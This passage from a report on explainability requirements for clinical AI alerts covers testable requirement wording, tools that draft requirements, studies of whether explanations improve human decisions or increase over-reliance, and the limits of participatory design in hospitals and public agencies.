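| 1. The alert must be explainable. | Almost everything. A manual in a drawer might satisfy it. |
| 2. The alert must be explainable to night-shift nurses, during a shift, with respect to why it appeared. | Whether to show a chart, a sentence or something else, and what counts as the reason |
| 3. When a night-shift nurse opens an alert, the system shows the blood pressure reading that caused it. | What "caused" means, how the reading should look, and how anyone would know that the nurse understood |

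A developer could start work on draft 3, but "caused" needs a definition. A reading caused the alert if replacing it with the patient's two-week average makes the alert disappear. For example, if the patient's upper reading averages 140 and tonight's is 182, the tester replaces 182 with 140 and runs the model again. If the alert stays, the screen shows the wrong reading, or several readings together are responsible. The definition therefore also lets the tester check whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

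The fourth draft splits the requirement into five, so that a tester can tell which part has failed.

| Part | Requirement | The tester fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Content | When a nurse opens an alert, the first screen shows the reading that caused it, its time and the patient's 14-day average. | Any of 50 stored single-cause alerts shows a wrong value, or stays on after the tester replaces the named reading with the average |
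| Exception | If no single reading caused the alert, the screen shows "No single cause" and the last three readings. | Any of ten alerts with several causes names only one |
| Format | The explanation fits on the ward phone without scrolling and has at most 30 words and no chart. | Any of the 60 alerts breaks a limit |
| Time limit | The explanation appears within two seconds after the nurse opens the alert. | Any of the 60 alerts takes longer on the ward's network |
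| Understanding | Within 30 seconds of opening a single-cause alert, a nurse can name the reading and say how it differs from the patient's average. | Fewer than 18 of 20 night-shift nurses who had no part in the design can do this |

Even this version is incomplete. If replacing either of two readings would cancel the alert, the developer has to ask which one to show, but a nurse can answer that question.

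The nurses should also set the 30-second limit and choose the phone, because they know how long they have and what they carry. Setting the pass mark takes some arithmetic. Suppose only 70% of nurses would understand the explanation. It would still pass a test with ten nurses and a pass mark of nine about 15% of the time by luck, but it would pass a test with 20 nurses and a pass mark of 18 less than 4% of the time. An explanation that 95% of nurses understand would pass either test more than 90% of the time.

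Only the last requirement must be tested with nurses, so a team in a hurry may skip that test. In experiments by Nahar and colleagues, students complied with a written policy more often once their marks depended on it, but their explanations hardly became easier to understand. A team that tests only content, format and speed could get the same result.

The test should also include false alerts. If a caregiver types 182 when the reading was 128, the explanation will correctly name 182 as the cause, and the nurse may notice the mistake by comparing that number with the 14-day average. The team could add a requirement that nurses spot a certain share of such errors.

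### Three stages at Daimler Truck

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* suggests that experienced people find explanation requirements hard to write. After collecting explanation needs for the driver-assistance feature, the eight engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck wrote requirements and checked them. They tried three techniques at each stage and said aloud what they found difficult.

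| Stage | Techniques | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting needs | Interviews, brainstorming, task analysis | People meant different things by "explanation" and gave priority to performance and safety |
| Writing requirements | Structured sentences, use case diagrams, graphs of goals and trade-offs | Explanation overlapped with fairness and accountability, and people didn't know how to make it measurable |
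| Checking requirements | Structured feedback, walkthroughs, comparison with legal rules | Criteria were vague, and legal terms were hard to interpret |

After the first stage, the researchers and participants merged everyone's requirements into one document that all the groups then used, so any vague wording in it could reach every group. By the last stage, participants often discussed whether a sentence was clear instead of whether the explanation would help anyone understand or decide.

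The graphs helped people think about how explanations affect other goals, but they were hard to manage without a stable understanding of the system, which nobody has during early discussions.

The confusion over what an explanation is extends beyond this company. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), a review of research, lists the lack of a consistent definition among the main difficulties with explainability.

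These results are preliminary, and because only two or three people tried each technique, the study can't show which works best. No lawyers took part, which made it harder to compare the requirements with the rules. The lack of drivers may also have contributed to the vagueness. A driver might have said that she needs to know whether the truck reacted to a cyclist or a road sign.

### A writing guideline and a tool

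In 2026, Obaidi and colleagues published a guideline for writing explanation requirements. They screened 70 papers, kept eight, and interviewed three developers, which gave them 24 possible qualities of a good requirement. They reduced these to 21, asked 20 practitioners which were most useful, and included ten in the final guideline.

| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Avoid words such as "fast" or "intuitive" that people can interpret differently |
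| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria, such as times or counts |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Describe one thing per requirement |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" or "attractive" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
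| Completeness | State who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result |

Clarity, understandability and readability are hard to tell apart, and singularity and completeness can conflict. For example, a requirement that put everything about the nurse's alert into one sentence would be complete but not singular.

The list reflects what practitioners find useful, which may differ from what improves software. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) points out that researchers have produced many rules for writing requirements but little evidence that they matter.

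The ten properties don't include correctness, although practitioners rated it highly. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can tell from a requirement's text alone whether it matches what people need. For example, "When a nurse opens an alert, the screen shows the Shapley value of every input to two decimal places" does well on most of the ten properties and would be easy to build and test, but the nurse would have no use for it.

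They also built a tool around the guideline. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft a requirement from a user's comment, score it on each property and suggest changes. The person using the tool decides what to keep.

Six practitioners, three of them requirements engineers by job title, tried it on needs taken from app reviews. Each wrote three requirements by hand, using the guideline, and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen software developers then compared the results and saw no significant difference in quality. They chose the tool's version as more helpful for implementation 124 times and the handwritten version 107 times, with 93 ties.

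Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the saving may come from practice. The estimated saving is also very uncertain, ranging from none to more than half the time. With only 18 developers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in quality, so its result doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. Because people used the guideline in both conditions, the study also doesn't show whether the guideline helps.

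An earlier study makes the time saving more believable. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, had eight requirements engineers write requirements with and without a tool based on ChatGPT 3.5. Half the comparison ran with the tool first, and the tool still cut the time by about half. Such tools probably do speed up drafting. But the 2026 tool saved 26 seconds per requirement, far less than the time a team needs to find out what nurses want.

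### Why a draft doesn't replace asking users

The 2025 study also compared the quality of the drafts. Four engineers had written requirements for 58 reviews of the music app Spotify, and ChatGPT had written its own. The eight engineers, who had written none of them, chose between the two versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the handwritten version 296 times and ChatGPT's 168 times, mainly because of relevance and correctness.

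Current language models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably write better drafts. The more lasting problem is that a user's review leaves out details that a requirement needs. The 2026 tool turned one comment into a requirement for explanations that "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It suggested tooltips and clearer error messages, but didn't specify which part of the interface was confusing or when an explanation should appear. Another draft was a request to fix a bug that gave incorrect quantities of juice in a shopping list. A better model might detect that information is missing, but somebody would still have to ask the user for it.

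People may not notice these gaps themselves. In the 2025 study, all eight engineers felt confident or very confident about the requirements they had written with the tool, while six felt that way about those they wrote by hand. Yet they had mostly preferred handwritten requirements when they didn't know the source.

Reviews also come only from people who use a product and bother to write about it, so they miss a caregiver who stops sending readings because the chatbot confuses him. Asking more people in the same way may not be enough, since in the German comparison of interviews, focus groups and surveys, each method turned up largely different needs.

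Before a meeting with nurses, a tool could still draft the alert requirement and mark all the numbers it invented, such as the 30 seconds, so that the nurses can correct them.

### Revising requirements once people use the system

After release, a team can use feedback from people using the system instead of relying on what people imagine they will need. The Spotify reviews came from a larger collection, in which researchers checked 4,495 reviews and found that 2,186 expressed a need for explanation. For a hospital alert, the feedback will come from support desk calls, incident reports and the reasons nurses give for dismissing alerts, rather than from app reviews.

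The team should keep the original complaint beside the requirement. A complaint can't replace a full requirement, since developers in the 2026 study disagreed about how helpful the original reviews were for implementation, but it helps when someone later wants to change the wording. Suppose a developer wants to remove the 14-day average to make room on the phone. If the record shows that nurses use it to spot typing errors, the developer knows what would be lost and whom to ask. The ten properties don't include this kind of traceability, although it was among the original 24.

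Some complaints require a change to the system. If nurses keep asking about alerts caused by mistyped readings, the hospital could have the chatbot ask the caregiver to confirm any unusual value, which would leave fewer false alerts to explain.

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), based on interviews with designers and developers, notes that explainability may be required only until users understand how a model works, though they may still need it for checking and troubleshooting. An experienced nurse might want to see only the reading, with the rest one tap away. But agency nurses may start every month, so the team should repeat the understanding test with new staff before hiding anything.

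The team should also repeat the tests for each new version of the model, though passing them may not be enough. Suppose the old model gave "No single cause" for one alert in ten, and the new one gives it for six in ten because it combines readings in more complicated ways. The new model could still meet every requirement in the example, yet most alerts would no longer give the nurse a reason. The nurses accepted this exception when it was rare, so the team should track how often it appears and set a limit with them.

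## Whether early involvement improves systems and decisions

With early involvement, the design team may discover more explanation needs, users may like the explanations better, users may make better decisions, and the people affected by those decisions may be treated more fairly. Some of these benefits can occur without the others, as when a nurse likes an explanation that leads her to treat a false alarm as real.

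No published study appears to have tested the proposal directly by comparing co-designed AI explanations with ones that developers made alone, or early involvement with late. For example, the experiments by Nahar and colleagues had no group that could talk to users.

The closest comparison concerns ordinary alerts, not AI explanations. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a randomised trial in primary care, compared two alerts about prescribing a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. One was a commercial product, and the other followed design best practices. Clinicians dismissed the commercial alert outright 42 times out of 59, and the best-practice alert 40 times out of 106. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the best-practice alerts and none of the commercial ones. The difference is large, but the trial compared two complete designs, so it can't show what involving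 users contributed.

More evidence supports the first benefit, finding needs. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop or test AI tools. In nine studies, staff exposed mismatches between technical assumptions and clinical reasoning, and the teams changed their designs. In six studies, staff helped to identify the variables for training the model, which is the kind of early influence the proposal is meant to achieve. But these are mostly teams' accounts of their own projects, and no parallel team worked without users for comparison.

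### Why liking an explanation is not enough

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got no explanation of the answers, another got useful explanations, and the third got "placebic" ones, which sounded like explanations but contained no new information.

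Participants then did ten more cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy. Those who had read the useful explanations earned more than either other group. The empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

Giving people the explanation format they prefer may not matter much. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with software that searches for the best settings for a task. Explanations improved their performance, but people who didn't get their preferred format performed as well as those who got it.

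A team can also produce explanations that people like without inviting users to a workshop. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, developers wrote explanations by hand and with a tool. Seventeen users compared the two versions and preferred the tool-supported one 117 times and the handwritten one 54 times, with 33 ties. If popularity were the aim, a writing tool might achieve it with fewer resources than co-design.

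People can also judge predictions poorly when they are given explanations they like. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, predictions of whether ten real COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, with three kinds of explanation. The clinicians preferred SHAP because it was simple. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

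That figure has three limitations. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been best for the patient. Clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more trusting. And every case came with explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations caused the agreement.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

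A better test is whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience buying or assessing used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. An AI gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and was right about 12 of the 16. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

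| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but always following the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups was. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often, which was usually the right choice. People who saw explanations overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

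Whether more agreement is a benefit depends on how often the AI is right. Between the first row and the last, people followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the net effect is:

0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points more correct decisions

Now suppose the AI were right only 38% of the time, which is the share of evaluated TREWS sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed. If people reacted to the fuller screen in the same way, the result would be:

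0.38 × 9.6 − 0.62 × 8.4 = −1.6 points

This shows that the same screen could improve decisions with one model and worsen them with another. It doesn't predict what would happen in a hospital. Clinicians would probably be more sceptical of an AI that was so often wrong, and missing sepsis is much worse than examining a patient who doesn't have it.

Seeing the separate verdicts from the photographs and specifications made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes when the verdicts agreed, and made no difference when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, people overrode 25% of the wrong advice if they could see them and 37.5% if they couldn't. They took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

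Explanations are more likely to help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, correct or not. People over-relied less when an answer listed its sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict from the same screen, and some also saw a written explanation. Most people found the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who saw written explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed flawed.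 Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much access to them improved decisions.

Sources may reassure people who never read them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering task in which over-reliance was lower when sources were listed, although people clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, and a respectable-looking link to a page that didn't support the answer might have increased over-reliance.

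Earlier experiments had similar results. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite two from 2021, by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, as evidence that explanations can fail to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it. They also cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than accepting it blindly. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

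Some studies are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training on radiology reports. On questions that such readers tended to get wrong by themselves, they answered correctly 88.9% of the time when correct AI advice came with an explanation and 76.4% when it did not. This improvement would help a patient reading a report at home, but the figures cover only cases in which the AI was right.

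Other factors may matter more than the explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### What to ask in a design session

Asking users which explanation they prefer can therefore lead a team to choose one that makes errors more convincing. Mishra and colleagues note that practitioners who work with AI diagnostic tools have asked to see what each type of data contributed. The request is reasonable, and workshop participants might well approve it, but in the car experiment a similar display made people less likely to catch mistakes when the verdicts agreed.

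A safer approach is to have users make decisions before they give opinions. For example, a team could show nurses 12 past alerts, four of them false, and have them decide what to do about each. Only half the nurses would see the explanations. The team would count how many correct alerts each group followed and how many false ones it rejected, and only then ask the nurses what they liked. A session with six nurses can't detect a difference of a few percentage points, but it may reveal that nobody noticed an obvious error.

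Participants should include people with different levels of AI experience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled people without AI experience more than any other format. When the AI wrongly disagreed with their first choice and gave a written explanation, they switched to its answer 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time with written explanations and 59.0% with bar charts. A team that tested only on colleagues with AI experience might therefore choose written explanations, which could mislead users without that experience.

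The team should also ask users what they would check before acting. If a nurse says she would check when the blood pressure was last measured, the screen could show that time beside the reading. This is more likely to help her catch an error than a longer explanation of the model's reasoning.

Preferences still matter. If two formats lead to equally good decisions, there is no reason to impose the one that people dislike. Research also supports some preferences. Participants in the chest X-ray workshop wanted to see the image before the AI's diagnosis. This resembles "cognitive forcing", in which people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, though it takes more effort.

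### Fairer treatment

There is little evidence that involving people leads to fairer treatment, partly because design sessions rarely cover fairness. In most of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, researchers did not explicitly discuss fairness or bias with participants. In four studies, participants raised related concerns, such as a model performing unevenly across patient groups.

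Explaining a model doesn't remove its bias. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

Staff who can depart from a score may improve fairness more. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county pursued calls about Black and white children. Workers reduced the disparity to 9% by considering each family's wider situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. A co-designed explanation might help workers do this, but the analysis did not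 test one.

### How often people take part, and when

Most hospital AI projects don't involve staff early enough to test whether early involvement helps. In the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues examined, teams usually reported involving staff in one phase, mainly design or evaluation, and seldom throughout. Only eight studies explicitly called their approach co-design, co-creation or participatory design, and many of the others relied on interviews or usability tests. Staff contributed to the choice of variables, the labelling of data and the explanations, but developers mostly decided on the model.

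In the reviewed studies, physicians took part more often than nurses, and other professions took part only occasionally. Rambach and colleagues warn that this imbalance can affect what the model learns. Nurses notice small changes in behaviour during continuous care, but electronic records don't always capture them in a form that a model can use. If no nurse is present when the team chooses the data, the team may not notice what is missing. The review looked for studies involving clinical staff, so it can't show how often patients take part in other projects.

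In *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025) looked at 11 studies specifically of explainable systems. Only four involved users before the team had designed or selected the model, and two of those four involved just two people each at that stage. Some teams may have consulted users earlier without reporting it, but these numbers help explain why nobody has compared early with late involvement.

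*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI systems that record children's emergency treatment, cites a still lower figure. A review screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with value-sensitive design, a method for building people's values into technology. The review may have missed projects that involved people properly, because excellent workshops under another name wouldn't have counted. It is more revealing that most of the nine considered individual values such as trust and autonomy, while equity and institutional accountability were largely absent.

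### Participation without influence

Critics argue that involving people can make a decision look legitimate when the organisation has already taken it. Research on the "participatory turn", the growing interest in participation among AI designers, supports part of this criticism. In a 2023 survey of more than 80 papers, cited by Pandey and Saxena, Delgado and colleagues found that most projects consulted people without giving them power over decisions. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) warn that participation can reinforce power imbalances even when everyone means well.

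Pandey and Saxena think the problem persists because of how public agencies record participation. They examined 22 documents about three systems in the United States. In its official FAQ, Allegheny County states, "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project," and counts six project-specific meetings. But the "external stakeholders" at such meetings were people and groups such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents records participation by any of the families the tool scores.

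Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", in which an agency that consults a community decides in advance what it will record, such as attendance or concerns about data security. Objections to using poverty as a sign of risk, or demands not to use the system at all, don't fit these categories and aren't recorded, but the agency can still truthfully report that it consulted the community.

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a hearing in 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. One member explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool, but this didn't answer Petty's objection.

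An elected council can listen to an objection and still reject it, so losing the vote doesn't prove that participation was a sham, and a council's failure to answer the objection is better evidence. Official documents may leave out discussions that influenced officials. Pandey and Saxena chose three contentious American cases, none of them about the design of explanations, so the cases can't show how common sham participation is in hospitals.

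The criticism still applies to explanation workshops. Organisers who ask how to explain a risk score are assuming that the hospital will use the score. If a patient says "don't score me", the organisers may have nowhere to record it, because it isn't a need for an explanation.

Pandey and Saxena propose giving people power over decisions before holding workshops. In Oakland, California, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. This puts the burden of proof on the city. But the commission can't veto a purchase, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested. Detroit also passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote, but it exempted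 emergencies and let the police define them.

Individuals can also have the power to refuse. De Masi and colleagues propose that a hospital contact the family within 48 hours of recording a child's emergency treatment and explain each possible use of the recording, such as training staff or developing an algorithm. The family could allow or refuse each use separately, and the most restrictive settings would apply until they chose.

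Publishing reasons would address what happened in Detroit. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system. A hospital could publish every objection raised in a workshop, including objections to having the system at all, alongside its answer. The hospital wouldn't have to agree, but outsiders could judge whether it had answered each objection.

People could also choose their own representatives. In UTOPIA, one of the early Scandinavian projects, trade unions gave workers authority that didn't depend on their employer. A hospital that picks its own patient advisers may favour agreeable ones, even unintentionally. It could instead ask a patients' association to elect them and a union to choose the nurses. Elected representatives may still overlook people who don't belong to an association, so the team would need other ways to reach them.

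Finally, organisations can pay participants. Rambach and colleagues found reports of payment or protected working time in five of the 37 studies. They see payment as a way to recognise people's work and expertise, and warn that unpaid involvement can become more selective and harder to sustain. Payment makes it easier for people to attend but gives them no influence over the decision, so it can't replace the other measures.

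### What involvement costs

Sixteen of the 37 studies reported that limited time or organisational constraints restricted involvement. The six Geneva workshops, for example, took between 120 and 174 hours of participants' time in total, not counting recruitment, preparation and analysis.

Keeping the same people involved is also difficult. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops about future AI agents, with 8, 6 and 43 participants. The first two groups, from the general public, built 14 models from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. The researchers then needed a third workshop with officials, industry and AI experts to judge which ideas were feasible. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more views but meant that the people who had made the models weren't there to explain them.

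Some hospital teams saved time by shortening feedback sessions or letting staff respond when it suited them. This works for comments on a draft screen but less well for a disagreement between nurses and physicians, who may need to hear each other's reasons. One team in the review held separate walkthroughs for the two professions to reduce the influence of hierarchy on the answers, but this means running more sessions.

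A hospital that wants nurses at these sessions has to pay for cover on the ward. Otherwise, the people most likely to attend are those who can rearrange their own working day, and the team may end up working with senior physicians to design an alert that nurses will use.
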